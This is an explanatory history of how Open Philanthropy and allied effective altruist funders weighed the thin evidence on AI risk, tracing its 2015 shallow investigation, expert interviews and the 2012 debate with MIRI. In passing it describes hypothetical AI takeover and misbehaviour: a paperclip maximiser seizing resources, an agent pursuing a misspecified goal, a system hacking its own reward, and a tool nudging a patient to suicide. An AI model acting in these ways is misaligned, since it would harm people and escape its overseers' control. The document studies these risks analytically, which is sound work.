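# How effective altruist funders came to prioritise AI safety despite a thin academic base, 2015 to 2023

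## The funders, the movement and the field as they stood in 2014

Between 2015 and 2023, a small group of philanthropic funders made the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) one of their leading causes. The largest was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a San Francisco grantmaker that advises Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, on giving away their fortune. These funders belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. They used "AI safety" to mean work to prevent catastrophic harm from future AI systems far more capable than those that existed at the time.

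Foundations often back unfashionable causes, but this case is unusual because some of the people involved were known for demanding proof. When they turned to AI, few academics worked on its catastrophic risks and most AI researchers did not share the worry. They also published far more of their reasoning than foundations usually do, so readers can follow the decision and judge whether each step was sound. Whether AI is dangerous is a separate question, because a funder could have been right for bad reasons or wrong despite arguing carefully from the evidence of 2015.

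### From proven charities to open-ended giving

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld were investment analysts who wanted to donate some of their own money and struggled to find out which charities worked. In 2007 they left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former co-workers and started GiveWell to answer that question for other donors too. Karnofsky (2012) recalled in *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research* that they asked charities for a convincing case that their work was proven, cost-effective and scalable. There had to be empirical evidence that a programme improved lives, the good done per dollar had to be high, and more money had to buy more of the same.

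Few charities met GiveWell's standard of evidence. The best evidence concerned types of programme, such as handing out insecticide-treated bed nets, and charities' own data seldom added much to it. Nearly all the programmes with strong evidence were in global health and nutrition. By 2012 GiveWell had two top charities and did not expect to find more soon. Karnofsky concluded that it should loosen the standard, since waiting for new candidates would leave "a lot of potential for impact on the table". His argument shows that few candidates were left under the old standard, but he expressed only a hope that loosening it would lead to better uses of money. In the same essay, while explaining why charities follow their donors' wishes, he observed that a funder who sets a poor agenda suffers only the consequences it chooses to impose on itself. The remark applies equally to his own organisation,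 which was about to become a funder.

Tuna and Moskovitz funded the experiment. Marc Gunther, who profiled their giving for *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, put Moskovitz's net worth at about $14.3 billion at the end of 2017 and reported that the couple meant to give nearly all of it away in their lifetimes. Moskovitz was busy with a second company, so Tuna left the *Wall Street Journal* to manage the giving. She read the philosopher Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, which features GiveWell's work, met Karnofsky, and joined GiveWell's board in 2011. The couple started their foundation, Good Ventures, the same year.

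GiveWell and Good Ventures began looking together for opportunities beyond proven charities under the name GiveWell Labs, which they renamed Open Philanthropy in August 2014. Karnofsky (2014) explained in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that the project was turning into "something extremely different" from the search for evidence-backed charities. At first it was only a brand, with a logo and a website, and it became a separate organisation in 2017. The whole operation was small, with GiveWell growing from 11 to 18 full-time staff over the year or so to early 2015, and five of the 18 working mainly on Open Philanthropy. Donors gave about $28 million to GiveWell's top charities in 2014, more than half of it from Good Ventures.

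### Who could decide what

GiveWell's *The Open Philanthropy Project* (2015), a board paper from June of that year, describes the formal division of powers. GiveWell's staff researched giving opportunities, and Good Ventures decided whether to fund them. Karnofsky ran daily operations. Tuna, as president of Good Ventures, approved grants and passed the largest ones to her grants team or her board.

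Much of Karnofsky's influence came from his place in that chain. Tuna could turn a grant down, but the research behind it reached her from people he managed. He also thought few people should set strategy, arguing in a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy that a compromise among many people with different views is likely to be reasonable but unlikely to be extraordinary. At the time, each grant needed both his approval and Tuna's. In the long run he wanted to leave each cause to the staff member who knew most about it, who would consult outside specialists but be free to overrule them. A public science agency would normally send a proposal to a panel of researchers in the field, but this arrangement did not require one.

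The leadership's views on AI differed at first. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Alexander Berger (2014), one of Karnofsky's senior colleagues, provisionally ranked global catastrophic risks, meaning events bad enough to change humanity's long-term course for the worse. He put biosecurity first, research on geoengineering (deliberate cooling of the planet) second and AI third, and guessed that AI would receive less money than the other two. Karnofsky added a note to Berger's post saying he thought AI more promising "to a fairly substantial degree". Two years later he announced AI as a major priority.

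### The ideas they worked with

Effective altruists ask what else the same money could do before they give it. Instead of paying for a school library, for example, they might pay to add iodine to salt, which cheaply protects the mental development of children who lack it. Tuna told Gunther that this example, which came up in her early talks with Karnofsky, made her wonder how many other unglamorous and neglected causes there were. The moral premise came from Singer, who argued in 1972 that people who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant ought to do so. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, began building a movement around such ideas in the late 2000s. Tuna, Karnofsky and Berger all counted themselves members.

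They compared safe options with risky ones by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Karnofsky gave the example of two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other with a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. He would regard the two as equally promising, since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500. The result is only as reliable as the probabilities, and for an unprecedented event someone has to estimate those by judgement.

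Berger set aside natural disasters by considering how likely humanity's survival so far would have been under different levels of risk. If humanity had faced a 10 per cent chance of extinction in every 10,000 years, its chance of lasting 300,000 years would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. Somebody who began with even odds between that hypothesis and one of negligible danger should, on learning that humans are still here, cut the probability of the dangerous hypothesis from 50 per cent to about 4. Berger noted that this reasoning is complicated by the fact that nobody would be around to observe the histories in which humanity died out. Most importantly for AI, he also pointed out that a long record of survival is no evidence about the danger from technologies that are a few decades old or do not exist yet.

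Longtermism, a word that came into use a few years later, is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Combined with expected value, it can strongly favour reducing extinction risk. If 100 trillion people could still be born, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 100 million lives in expectation, far more than any supply of bed nets. This argument will not persuade people who give little weight to those not yet born, or who doubt that anyone can know they have shifted such a risk by one in a million. Berger's case for work on catastrophic risks depended partly on the weight a donor gives to future generations.

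Open Philanthropy chose its causes by three criteria, and his survey of disasters gives an example of each:

- Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Antibiotic resistance harms many people, but Berger did not think it could threaten civilisation, which had managed without antibiotics until about 1940.
- Neglectedness is how little others do about the problem. Climate change scored poorly because American philanthropists already spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on it.
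- Tractability is how far money can help. Enormous volcanic eruptions seemed more worrying than asteroids, but nobody could prevent them and forecasts were poor.

The neglectedness test gives an empty field the same high score whether nobody has looked at it or competent people have looked and found nothing worth their time. This weakness bears directly on AI, and funders need some other way to tell the two cases apart.

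### AI safety in 2014

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, was the older of the two institutes that made up most of the field. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, it first tried to hasten the arrival of machines more capable than people, then turned in 2005 to the dangers of such machines. A community of "rationalists", devoted to better reasoning, grew up around Yudkowsky and the blog LessWrong and came to overlap heavily with effective altruism. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) reports that the institute raised $1,237,557 in 2014, hired two research fellows and released 14 technical papers and reports. It also describes Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction as a surprisingly effective form of outreach.

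The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with a small part of a gift of more than £70 million from James Martin, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. FHI belonged to the philosophy faculty and studied threats to human survival, including AI. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* puts its 2013 budget at about £700,000. It also lists three newcomers that had no accounts yet: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the volunteer-run Future of Life Institute in Boston, and a Stanford project planned to study the effects of AI for a hundred years.

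AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates total spending on AI safety in 2014 at $1.75 million, almost all of it at MIRI and FHI. That is less than the two institutes' combined budgets, probably because much of FHI's work was on other subjects. The estimate covers only organisations that set out to reduce the risk from superintelligent machines, and leaves out computer scientists who worked for other reasons on related problems, such as proving that a program behaves as specified. A broader definition would give a larger field. Still, GiveWell's donors gave its top charities about sixteen times the estimated amount that year.

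Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the field its most detailed argument. He reasoned that once machines match people at most intellectual work, machines far beyond people might follow very soon. The first such system could then gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and what happened next would depend on its objective. Almost any objective is easier to reach with more resources. In Bostrom's example, an AI that runs a factory, and whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, converts first the Earth and then ever larger parts of the universe into paperclips. Such a machine could understand what its makers wanted and still pursue the goal they wrote down, which was not quite the same. The value alignment problem is how to give a powerful system objectives that match what people want, and Bostrom argued that failure could end in human extinction. The conclusion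 depends on every step. If progress were slow, for instance, people might notice a bad objective in a weak system and correct it before a strong one existed.

### Three meanings of a thin academic base

Critics and defenders of the funders often agree that AI safety had a thin academic base, but they can mean three different things by this.

In 2014 the field had few researchers and few papers. Its two institutes and $1.75 million make that hard to dispute, though a full count of that year's papers is hard to find. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* is meant to be complete only from 2016, and only for organisations with a safety focus. It contains 92 technical safety papers for 2019, after several years of growth. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* uses a different counting rule, and at the conferences it covers, the yearly number of safety papers rose more than a hundredfold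 between 2019 and 2026.

Few recognised experts endorsed the concern. Berger's impression in 2014 was that most academic AI researchers did not see the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk, although they did think accidents and AI-enabled crime worth preparing for. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of a leading AI textbook, was a prominent exception. The people who had thought longest about the danger mostly came from outside the discipline. Campos and Schiff relay the criticism that only a minority at MIRI and FHI had a background in technical AI research, so their concepts might not fit real systems. However, Berger had found no rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers to support the prevailing lack of concern. The specialists' doubts were therefore some evidence against the concern, but weaker evidence than a rejection based on careful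 study would have been.

A thin academic base can also mean that outsiders could not inspect the reasoning, and this was true of the funders as much as the field. At two important points in its 2015 review of AI risk, Open Philanthropy wrote that the reasoning behind its judgement "cannot be easily summarized" and rested on reading and many informal conversations. Its principal advisers were Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at Baidu, and Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford. GiveWell admitted in its review of 2014 that its public writing was well behind its private investigations, and in 2016 Karnofsky made it a principle not to expect to justify every decision fully in writing. The funders were still unusually open. Tuna posted notes on more than 100 of her early conversations, and Gunther judged Open Philanthropy more transparent than perhaps any other big foundation.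 Readers could usually learn what Open Philanthropy believed and whom it had consulted, but it was much harder to check whether its beliefs followed from the evidence.

A field can have few researchers, lack expert endorsement, or keep its reasoning closed to inspection, and each can occur without the others. A rare disease may have only a dozen researchers, all recognised specialists whose papers any physician can read. An intelligence agency may employ hundreds of experts whose reasoning no outsider can examine. The three conditions also bear differently on the decision to fund AI safety. A shortage of researchers counts in favour of funding under the neglectedness criterion, and money can fix it within a few years. A lack of expert endorsement is evidence about the claim itself, and the evidence is stronger the more closely experts have looked. Closed reasoning does not change how likely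 the claim is to be true, but it prevents others from checking it for mistakes. Funding more papers does not by itself persuade sceptical specialists, especially if the researchers were convinced before they began.

### Timeline, 2007 to 2023

The dates come from the organisations' own histories and from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

| Year | Events |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Karnofsky and Hassenfeld found GiveWell |
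| 2011 | Tuna and Moskovitz found Good Ventures; GiveWell Labs begins |
| 2012 | Karnofsky publishes a critique of the Singularity Institute, later MIRI |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*; GiveWell Labs becomes Open Philanthropy |
| 2015 | Puerto Rico conference and open letter on AI; Elon Musk gives $10 million to the Future of Life Institute; Open Philanthropy publishes its shallow investigation of AI risk; OpenAI launches |
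| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a major priority; the Center for Human-Compatible AI opens |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy grants $30 million to OpenAI and separates from GiveWell |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy starts its AI fellowship |
| 2019 | The Center for Security and Emerging Technology opens with $55 million from Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff launch Anthropic |
| 2022 | The FTX Future Fund starts and collapses; OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
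| 2023 | The Future of Life Institute calls for a pause in AI development; governments meet at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit |

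## What the 2015 shallow investigation examined and concluded

Open Philanthropy's first published case for working on AI risk was a shallow investigation, its term for a brief look at a cause to help decide what to study further. Open Philanthropy later explained that its staff already knew the arguments for concern and wanted to find out why mainstream computer scientists had hardly engaged with them. Karnofsky had suggested two possible answers in the note he added to Berger's survey in June 2014. Researchers might have good grounds for thinking that nobody needed to act yet, or they might have neglected a problem on which useful work was possible. He guessed that they had neglected it, 14 months before the investigation's results came out.

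### From the first interviews to Puerto Rico

In October 2013 Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, met Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, to discuss the institute's strategy. MIRI (2014) released a 62-page edited transcript. Karnofsky returned on 16 January 2014 for a broader conversation about threats to human survival, which fills 41 pages in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*. Berger then interviewed three senior computer scientists between February and April, and Steinhardt joined him for two of them.

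Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, told GiveWell that very advanced AI was a smaller concern than computer viruses and the handling of private data, and probably not a significant one for the next 20 to 40 years (*A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014*, 2014). He thought researchers had little incentive to build something that threatened society. But he could imagine a threat arising by accident in the very long run, and he thought the question deserved at least a little attention.

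Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University saw no evidence that machines were likely to improve themselves in an exponential chain reaction. One reason was limited memory, since CALO, a digital assistant he had worked on with funding from the American military, could run for only about a week before it filled its disks. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he describes nearer dangers from criminals, such as malware that mutates or imitates a bank's customers. Still, he wanted more safety research and thought grants would attract academics to it.

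Only Stuart Russell thought the long-term risk needed attention straight away. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he gave reasons for his colleagues' silence that had little to do with the merits of the argument. The subject reminded people of science fiction, some took it as an attack on their field, and most were busy with nearer problems. They also had no technical framework for studying it rigorously. Russell suggested sending about a dozen researchers on a one- or two-week retreat to start building one.

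Open Philanthropy listed all three interviews among its inputs, but it quoted only Russell's. Readers had to open the other two sets of notes to learn that Mitchell and Dietterich had doubts.

By October 2014 Howie Lempel, who led the work on catastrophic risks, was handling AI as one of several "lower-depth investigations", according to an update on Coefficient Giving's website. The staff then paused this work, except for reading major new material such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, because they had heard the Future of Life Institute was planning a conference on the subject. Lempel and Steinhardt attended the conference.

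The meeting took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Russell, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft among the members of the organising committee. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to MIRI, helped pay for it. Most of the programme dealt with jobs, law and the route to human-level AI. One three-hour session was about whether an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves, was science or fiction. Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke there, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel. Mitchell and Dietterich also attended the conference. The organisers kept the press out and barred participants from repeating one another's remarks without permission, so little is public beyond some slides and an open letter.

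In March 2015, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015) called the conference "a major update" and placed AI in the second tier of catastrophic risks, below biosecurity and level with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) summarises two sessions that spring in which Karnofsky discussed machine learning with his two advisers and the researcher Chris Olah. Open Philanthropy mentions some conversations without public notes, but names no professor its staff interviewed after April 2014.

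### The argument and what supports it

The cause report came out in August 2015. Its central claim is that people may this century build systems that can do most or all human intellectual work, and that this could lead to catastrophe through misuse or accident. It also argues that few people were preparing for this and that research might help. Besides the interviews and Bostrom's book, Open Philanthropy relied on a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, a 2015 essay by Steinhardt, and the open letter from Puerto Rico. Readers can use the report's footnotes to trace most of its premises to their support.

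| Premise | Support in the cause report |
|---|---|
| Machines may match people in most professions within 10 to 40 years | Citation: Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose answers Open Philanthropy had not vetted |
| Agents far more powerful than humans could control our fate, as we control that of other species | Undocumented "impressions", with credit to Yudkowsky and Bostrom |
| Even a small lead in intelligence could have enormous effects | Undocumented "impressions", with credit to Yudkowsky and Bostrom |
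| An agent with a flawed goal could take resources that people need | Citation: Bostrom's book and Russell's interview |
| Superhuman skill in programming, strategy or persuasion could bring an agent power | Citation: Bostrom's book |
| An agent's abilities could change too fast for trial and error | Adviser: Steinhardt's essay |
| Nobody clearly knows how to build an advanced agent that avoids all such problems | Reasoning that "cannot be easily summarized", and Bostrom's book |
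| Machine learning has progressed much further with knowledge than with goals | Reasoning that "cannot be easily summarized", and Steinhardt's essay |
| Misuse may matter as much as loss of control | Adviser: conversation with Amodei |
| Research done now could reduce the risk | Staff and advisers found it "intuitively plausible" |

The two undocumented premises draw on human evolution. Humans dominate other animals, probably because they are more intelligent, and they separated from their ape-like ancestors too recently for evolution to have changed their intelligence very much. So a modest difference in intelligence may have allowed humans to transform the planet, and a modest further difference in machines might have a similar effect. The analogy is suggestive, but it assumes that individual intelligence was the main reason for human dominance. If humans owe their position largely to language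 and to knowledge built up over many generations, a slightly more intelligent machine would not necessarily gain a comparable advantage.

In his argument about trial and error, Steinhardt compared a general-purpose agent with a bridge. Engineers can establish that a bridge is safe because it has to meet only a few requirements, such as staying up, and because they understand properties like tensile strength. A general-purpose agent would act in many settings, and nobody knew of a short list of properties that would guarantee its safety in all of them. It might also learn and run so fast that its abilities changed before anyone could correct a mistake.

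Open Philanthropy applied the phrase "cannot be easily summarized" to two premises. It nevertheless gave a clear summary of the argument for one, about knowledge and goals, drawn from Steinhardt's essay. A system with false beliefs makes wrong predictions and can correct itself, but it may never encounter evidence that its values are wrong. Readers can assess that argument for themselves. For the other premise, that nobody clearly knows how to build a safe agent, Open Philanthropy only referred readers to Bostrom, who considered many strategies and found serious difficulties with nearly all of them. This premise is modest, since one convincing design would refute it. But the case for funding depends heavily on it, because a philanthropist would have much less reason to step in if ordinary engineering were going to solve the problem anyway.

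Open Philanthropy drew heavily on Amodei and Steinhardt, quoting Steinhardt's essay five times in footnotes and citing conversations with Amodei six times. Amodei was the source for the possibility that governments would use machine learning to sift surveillance data. Open Philanthropy also warned that a country might automate much of its military strategy, and that nuclear deterrence could suffer if a rival saw this coming. Amodei thought this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI. MIRI and FHI had paid less attention to such dangers, so Open Philanthropy was adding to the existing debate.

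Both advisers had technical training that was scarce in the field, and consulting them was sensible. But some of the support that looks independent involved one of those advisers, Steinhardt. He sat in on two of the three interviews, represented Open Philanthropy in Puerto Rico and signed the open letter. In August 2015 Open Philanthropy (2015) also interviewed him about which computer security research might take decades to pay off. The advisers approved several of the paragraphs based on their comments, which makes it likely that Open Philanthropy reported their views correctly but is no evidence that the views were right.

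### The search for opponents

Open Philanthropy wrote that it had made "fairly extensive attempts" to find sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for. It chose a discussion on Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers debate, as broadly representative of what it had found. The discussion began with a talk by the technologist Jaron Lanier in the autumn of 2014. According to Utopia or Dystopia's *Is AI a Myth?* (2014), he dismissed current ideas about AI as a dangerous myth. MIRI's reply, *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), suggested that some participants had probably not had time to read *Superintelligence*, although they were partly responding to it.

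Russell also contributed, and Open Philanthropy adopted his assessment. He wrote that the real concern was machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of a badly specified goal, whereas many critics were attacking the idea that machines would become conscious and turn evil. If a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. The optimal solution may then be terrible for people who care about one of those variables. For example, a system that runs a factory at the lowest possible cost, with an objective that leaves out the river next door, will dump waste there whenever doing so saves money.

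This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the danger requires malice, but it does not address Mitchell's view that the danger was decades away or Dietterich's doubt about runaway improvement. Open Philanthropy therefore had better objections in its interview notes than the ones it chose to rebut. It listed timing and speed among its uncertainties but did not mention that two of its three interviewees had raised them. A website's responses to a provocative talk were an odd place to look for the strongest opposing case, although there was not much else to read, as Berger had noted in 2014.

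Russell also set a low standard, asking only for a convincing argument that the possibility was "more-than-infinitesimal". An argument that meets this standard gives people a reason to look into AI, but does little to help them decide whether to fund it ahead of pandemics. For further objections and replies, Open Philanthropy referred readers to a collection by Muehlhauser, who by then worked for GiveWell. Open Philanthropy agreed with much of the collection but had not examined it closely.

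### What the open letter could show

The open letter recommended more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". Many of the best-known people in the field signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and DeepMind's founders. It is hard to tell from a signature whether someone was worried about loss of control, because that was one topic among many in a separate document of research priorities linked to the letter. Someone who cared only about safe self-driving cars could also have signed. The document even quoted an earlier panel of AI researchers that had reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", though the panel did want more research.

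In its March update, GiveWell said the letter made it "fairly clear" that a wide range of experts saw real risks on which useful preparatory research was possible. By August, Open Philanthropy was unsure how many signatories meant to support research specifically on loss of control. The two statements are compatible because the August one concerns a narrower question, but that question is the one that matters for the catastrophic scenario.

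Open Philanthropy then argued that there was reason for concern whether or not the signatories supported such research. Their support would be a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not support it, they had signed without engaging with the question, and people well placed to examine the danger might be failing to do so, which was also a reason to lean towards concern and invest in preparation.

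As an argument about how likely the danger is, this cannot work. Let R be the claim that loss of control is a serious risk, and E the claim that the signatories meant to endorse it. Then

P(R) = P(E) × P(R given E) + P(not E) × P(R given not E).

The probability of R before anyone learns what the signatories meant is a weighted average of the two probabilities it could have afterwards, so it cannot be lower than both. Suppose someone gives R a probability of 20 per cent and E a probability of 50 per cent. If learning that E is true would raise the probability of R to 30 per cent, learning that E is false must lower it to 10 per cent. If the two figures would instead be 30 and 25 per cent, that person should already give R a probability of 27.5 per cent. Rationalists call this rule conservation of expected evidence, and Yudkowsky wrote a well-known essay about it.

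A weaker version of the argument still holds. In 2014, specialists might have been silent because they had studied the danger and dismissed it. Signatures would make that explanation less likely if they came from people who had never thought about the matter, or from people who agreed. Either finding could therefore make R more probable than it seemed before the letter. But inattention would do so only by weakening a reason for doubt, not by providing positive evidence of danger.

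The more charitable reading is that Open Philanthropy was talking about two of its criteria. Experts' endorsement bears on importance because it is evidence that the risk is real, while their inattention bears on neglectedness because it means a funder's money would not duplicate their work. The wording partly fits this reading, since "investing in preparation" concerns what to fund. Money for AI safety could then be well spent whatever the signatories had meant, even though the probability of the danger would differ between the two cases.

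Even so, Open Philanthropy left out a problem with each case. If the leaders of the field had endorsed the concern, it was ceasing to be neglected. Musk had just given $10 million, and about 300 applicants had asked for nearly $100 million. If the leaders had not engaged with it, the letter should not have counted as expert support for the catastrophic scenario.

Mitchell's and Dietterich's signatures were easier to interpret than the rest, because Open Philanthropy had notes of what each had thought a year earlier. Dietterich had wanted safety research while doubting that machines would improve themselves explosively, so he could have signed without changing his mind. Mitchell had favoured giving the question a little thought, and he too could have signed while still believing that the danger was decades off. The obvious way to find out what the others thought was to ask them, and Lempel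 and Steinhardt had just spent several days with many of them.

### Doubts, regulation and open questions

Open Philanthropy was frank about the weaknesses of its case. It called Bostrom's argument "highly speculative" and thought his specific scenarios unlikely. It also identified several ways in which the general danger might fail to materialise:

- Narrow systems, for example ones that only read scientific papers and propose experiments, might change the world so much that the risks looked quite different by the time general AI arrived.
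- Useful tools that do not pursue goals of their own might come before agents that do. Karnofsky had made this argument against MIRI in 2012.
- Being much more intelligent than humans might bring limited benefits, although Open Philanthropy thought this unlikely.
- A system might satisfy a bad objective harmlessly, by hacking itself and setting its own reward to the maximum.
- Progress from below human ability to above it might be slow. Chess programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

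Another doubt was whether to fund the work so early. The largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so other people might do the most important work later, when they understood the problem better, and early efforts might prove redundant. Open Philanthropy countered that many of the researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level machines within ten years. Citing Amodei, it added that a mature research field might take years to build.

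The investigation concluded that "extreme uncertainty", together with plausibility and very large stakes, favoured preparing. Uncertainty is the weakest of these reasons, because not knowing whether a probability is high or low is no reason to treat it as high. The stakes are enough to support the conclusion if the probability is not tiny, but the report doesn't estimate it. In 2014, Berger had been willing to guess that each of his leading risks might have at least a 1 per cent chance of causing extreme harm within 50 to 100 years.

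Even a rough calculation would have helped, because the loss-of-control scenario needs several things to happen together. Karnofsky acknowledged in a comment on the March update that scenarios requiring several specific events are less likely, other things being equal. If a catastrophe depends on four conditions, and each has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones hold, the overall probability is about 6 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is about 41 per cent. Either figure would justify a good deal of work on a threat to civilisation. At 5 per cent each, the probability falls below one in 100,000, and nothing in the cause report shows which of these estimates is closest to the truth. Misuse by governments or criminals would need a separate estimate, because it would not depend on the same four conditions.

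Open Philanthropy held that the risks and options were so poorly understood that advocating regulation "would be premature". It recognised that funding the field might provoke unnecessary rules, but guessed that funding would instead make them less likely. It reasoned that governments might regulate AI whatever philanthropists did, and that more careful thought would then produce better rules. Technical research seemed especially safe, because politicians might feel less need to intervene if they saw computer scientists taking the risks seriously. Open Philanthropy labelled these as guesses, and they are reasonable, but it cited no history of other technologies to support them.

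The investigation left fundamental questions for further study, including how soon advanced AI might arrive and what specific risks it would bring. It also left open which technical research mattered most, who should do it, what could be done about misuse, and whether misuse was a bigger danger than loss of control. Other questions were whether a philanthropist should pay for doctoral students and fellowships, and whether funders could borrow methods from fields such as nuclear weapons policy.

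### What the document was meant to decide

According to a note at the top of the version on GiveWell's website, staff usually worked on a shallow overview for a fixed amount of time and did not try to answer every question, nor did they research or vet it to the standard of their normal recommendations. Unlike a charity recommendation, a shallow overview only had to help staff decide whether a subject deserved more of their time.

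By that standard the cause report is adequate. The stakes were large, few people were working on the problem, some serious researchers were concerned, and a closer look would require few resources. The report gives no probability of catastrophe and no evidence that research would reduce the danger, and these gaps matter more if readers treat it as the justification for a major commitment.

The cause report is harder to judge only as a screening exercise because early decisions preceded it. AI was already a second-tier priority in March 2015, five months before the report appeared. Around May, staff told the Future of Life Institute to expect at least $1 million, as GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) discloses. GiveWell's write-ups were running late in general, not just those on AI. Still, the reasoning was published too late for outside critics to influence the first decisions.

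In September another *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015) from GiveWell announced that the cause had risen in priority and that staff were considering a full-time hire for it. After putting significant work into that first grant, they came to think that AI could occupy someone full-time, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*. They began a trial with Daniel Dewey, an FHI researcher who had helped run the grant competition. In 2024 Open Philanthropy described the cause report as its "first brief look" at the area and said that a 2016 essay by Karnofsky had superseded it.

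## How the absence of expert support stopped counting against the cause

In May 2012, four years before he made AI a priority, Karnofsky published a long case against giving money to the Singularity Institute, which became MIRI the next year. GiveWell's readers kept asking about the institute, and he posted his answer on LessWrong, where its supporters would see it. He had already written on GiveWell's blog in 2010 that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's arguments, and he counted this heavily against them. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal document from 2016, he described how he stopped counting the lack of expert support against the arguments, and called this the most important change in his thinking about AI between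 2012 and 2015.

### The 2012 critique of MIRI

MIRI wanted to develop a theory of "Friendliness", a mathematical account of goals that a vastly superhuman machine could pursue without harming people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) doubted that anyone could safely rely on such a theory. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if such a machine were switched on, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who compared the task with cryptography, where after decades of practice researchers still find mistakes in security proofs. Karnofsky also thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would not matter, partly because specialised systems might transform the world before a general one arrived.

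Karnofsky's remaining objection was that MIRI had overlooked the difference between "tools" and "agents". Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then takes that action, while a tool displays it with its likely consequences and leaves the decision to a person. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one, but does not drive the car. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he thought people should expect the same of very advanced AI. Such a tool might help its makers work out how to build a safe agent.

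Yudkowsky answered a month later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), arguing that a system which chooses what to tell people is already influencing events. He borrowed an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will certainly die soon, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. He added that trading programs and cars' stability controls act without asking anyone because human approval would be too slow. These are good reasons to doubt that tools would be harmless or that people would always prefer them, but a tool keeps some of its advantage because a person can ignore a bad plan.

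Karnofsky also doubted that MIRI was competent. A thief had taken $118,803 from it in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. Supporters cited the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as impressive backers, but Karnofsky found no statement by either man endorsing MIRI's specific views, and he suspected from their talks that both disagreed with those views. Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, read a draft of the criticism and conceded that the complaints were either correct or not yet clearly answered in MIRI's writing.

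Some supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. This resembles a puzzle that Yudkowsky had named "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. However little you believe the stranger, a large enough promise makes paying look worthwhile on paper. Karnofsky had answered such arguments on GiveWell's blog in 2011 by treating every estimate of a charity's value as a noisy measurement. Suppose the true values of charities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and somebody estimates one charity's value at X with a standard error that is also X. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, then gives an adjusted estimate of

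X / (X² + 1).

For X = 1 the adjusted value is 0.5, for X = 10 it is about 0.1, and for X = 1,000 it is about 0.001. A bigger claim with no more evidence behind it therefore has a lower adjusted value. This result depends on assuming a bell curve, which makes enormous values practically impossible from the start. Someone who believes a few charities are thousands of times better than the rest should discount large claims less.

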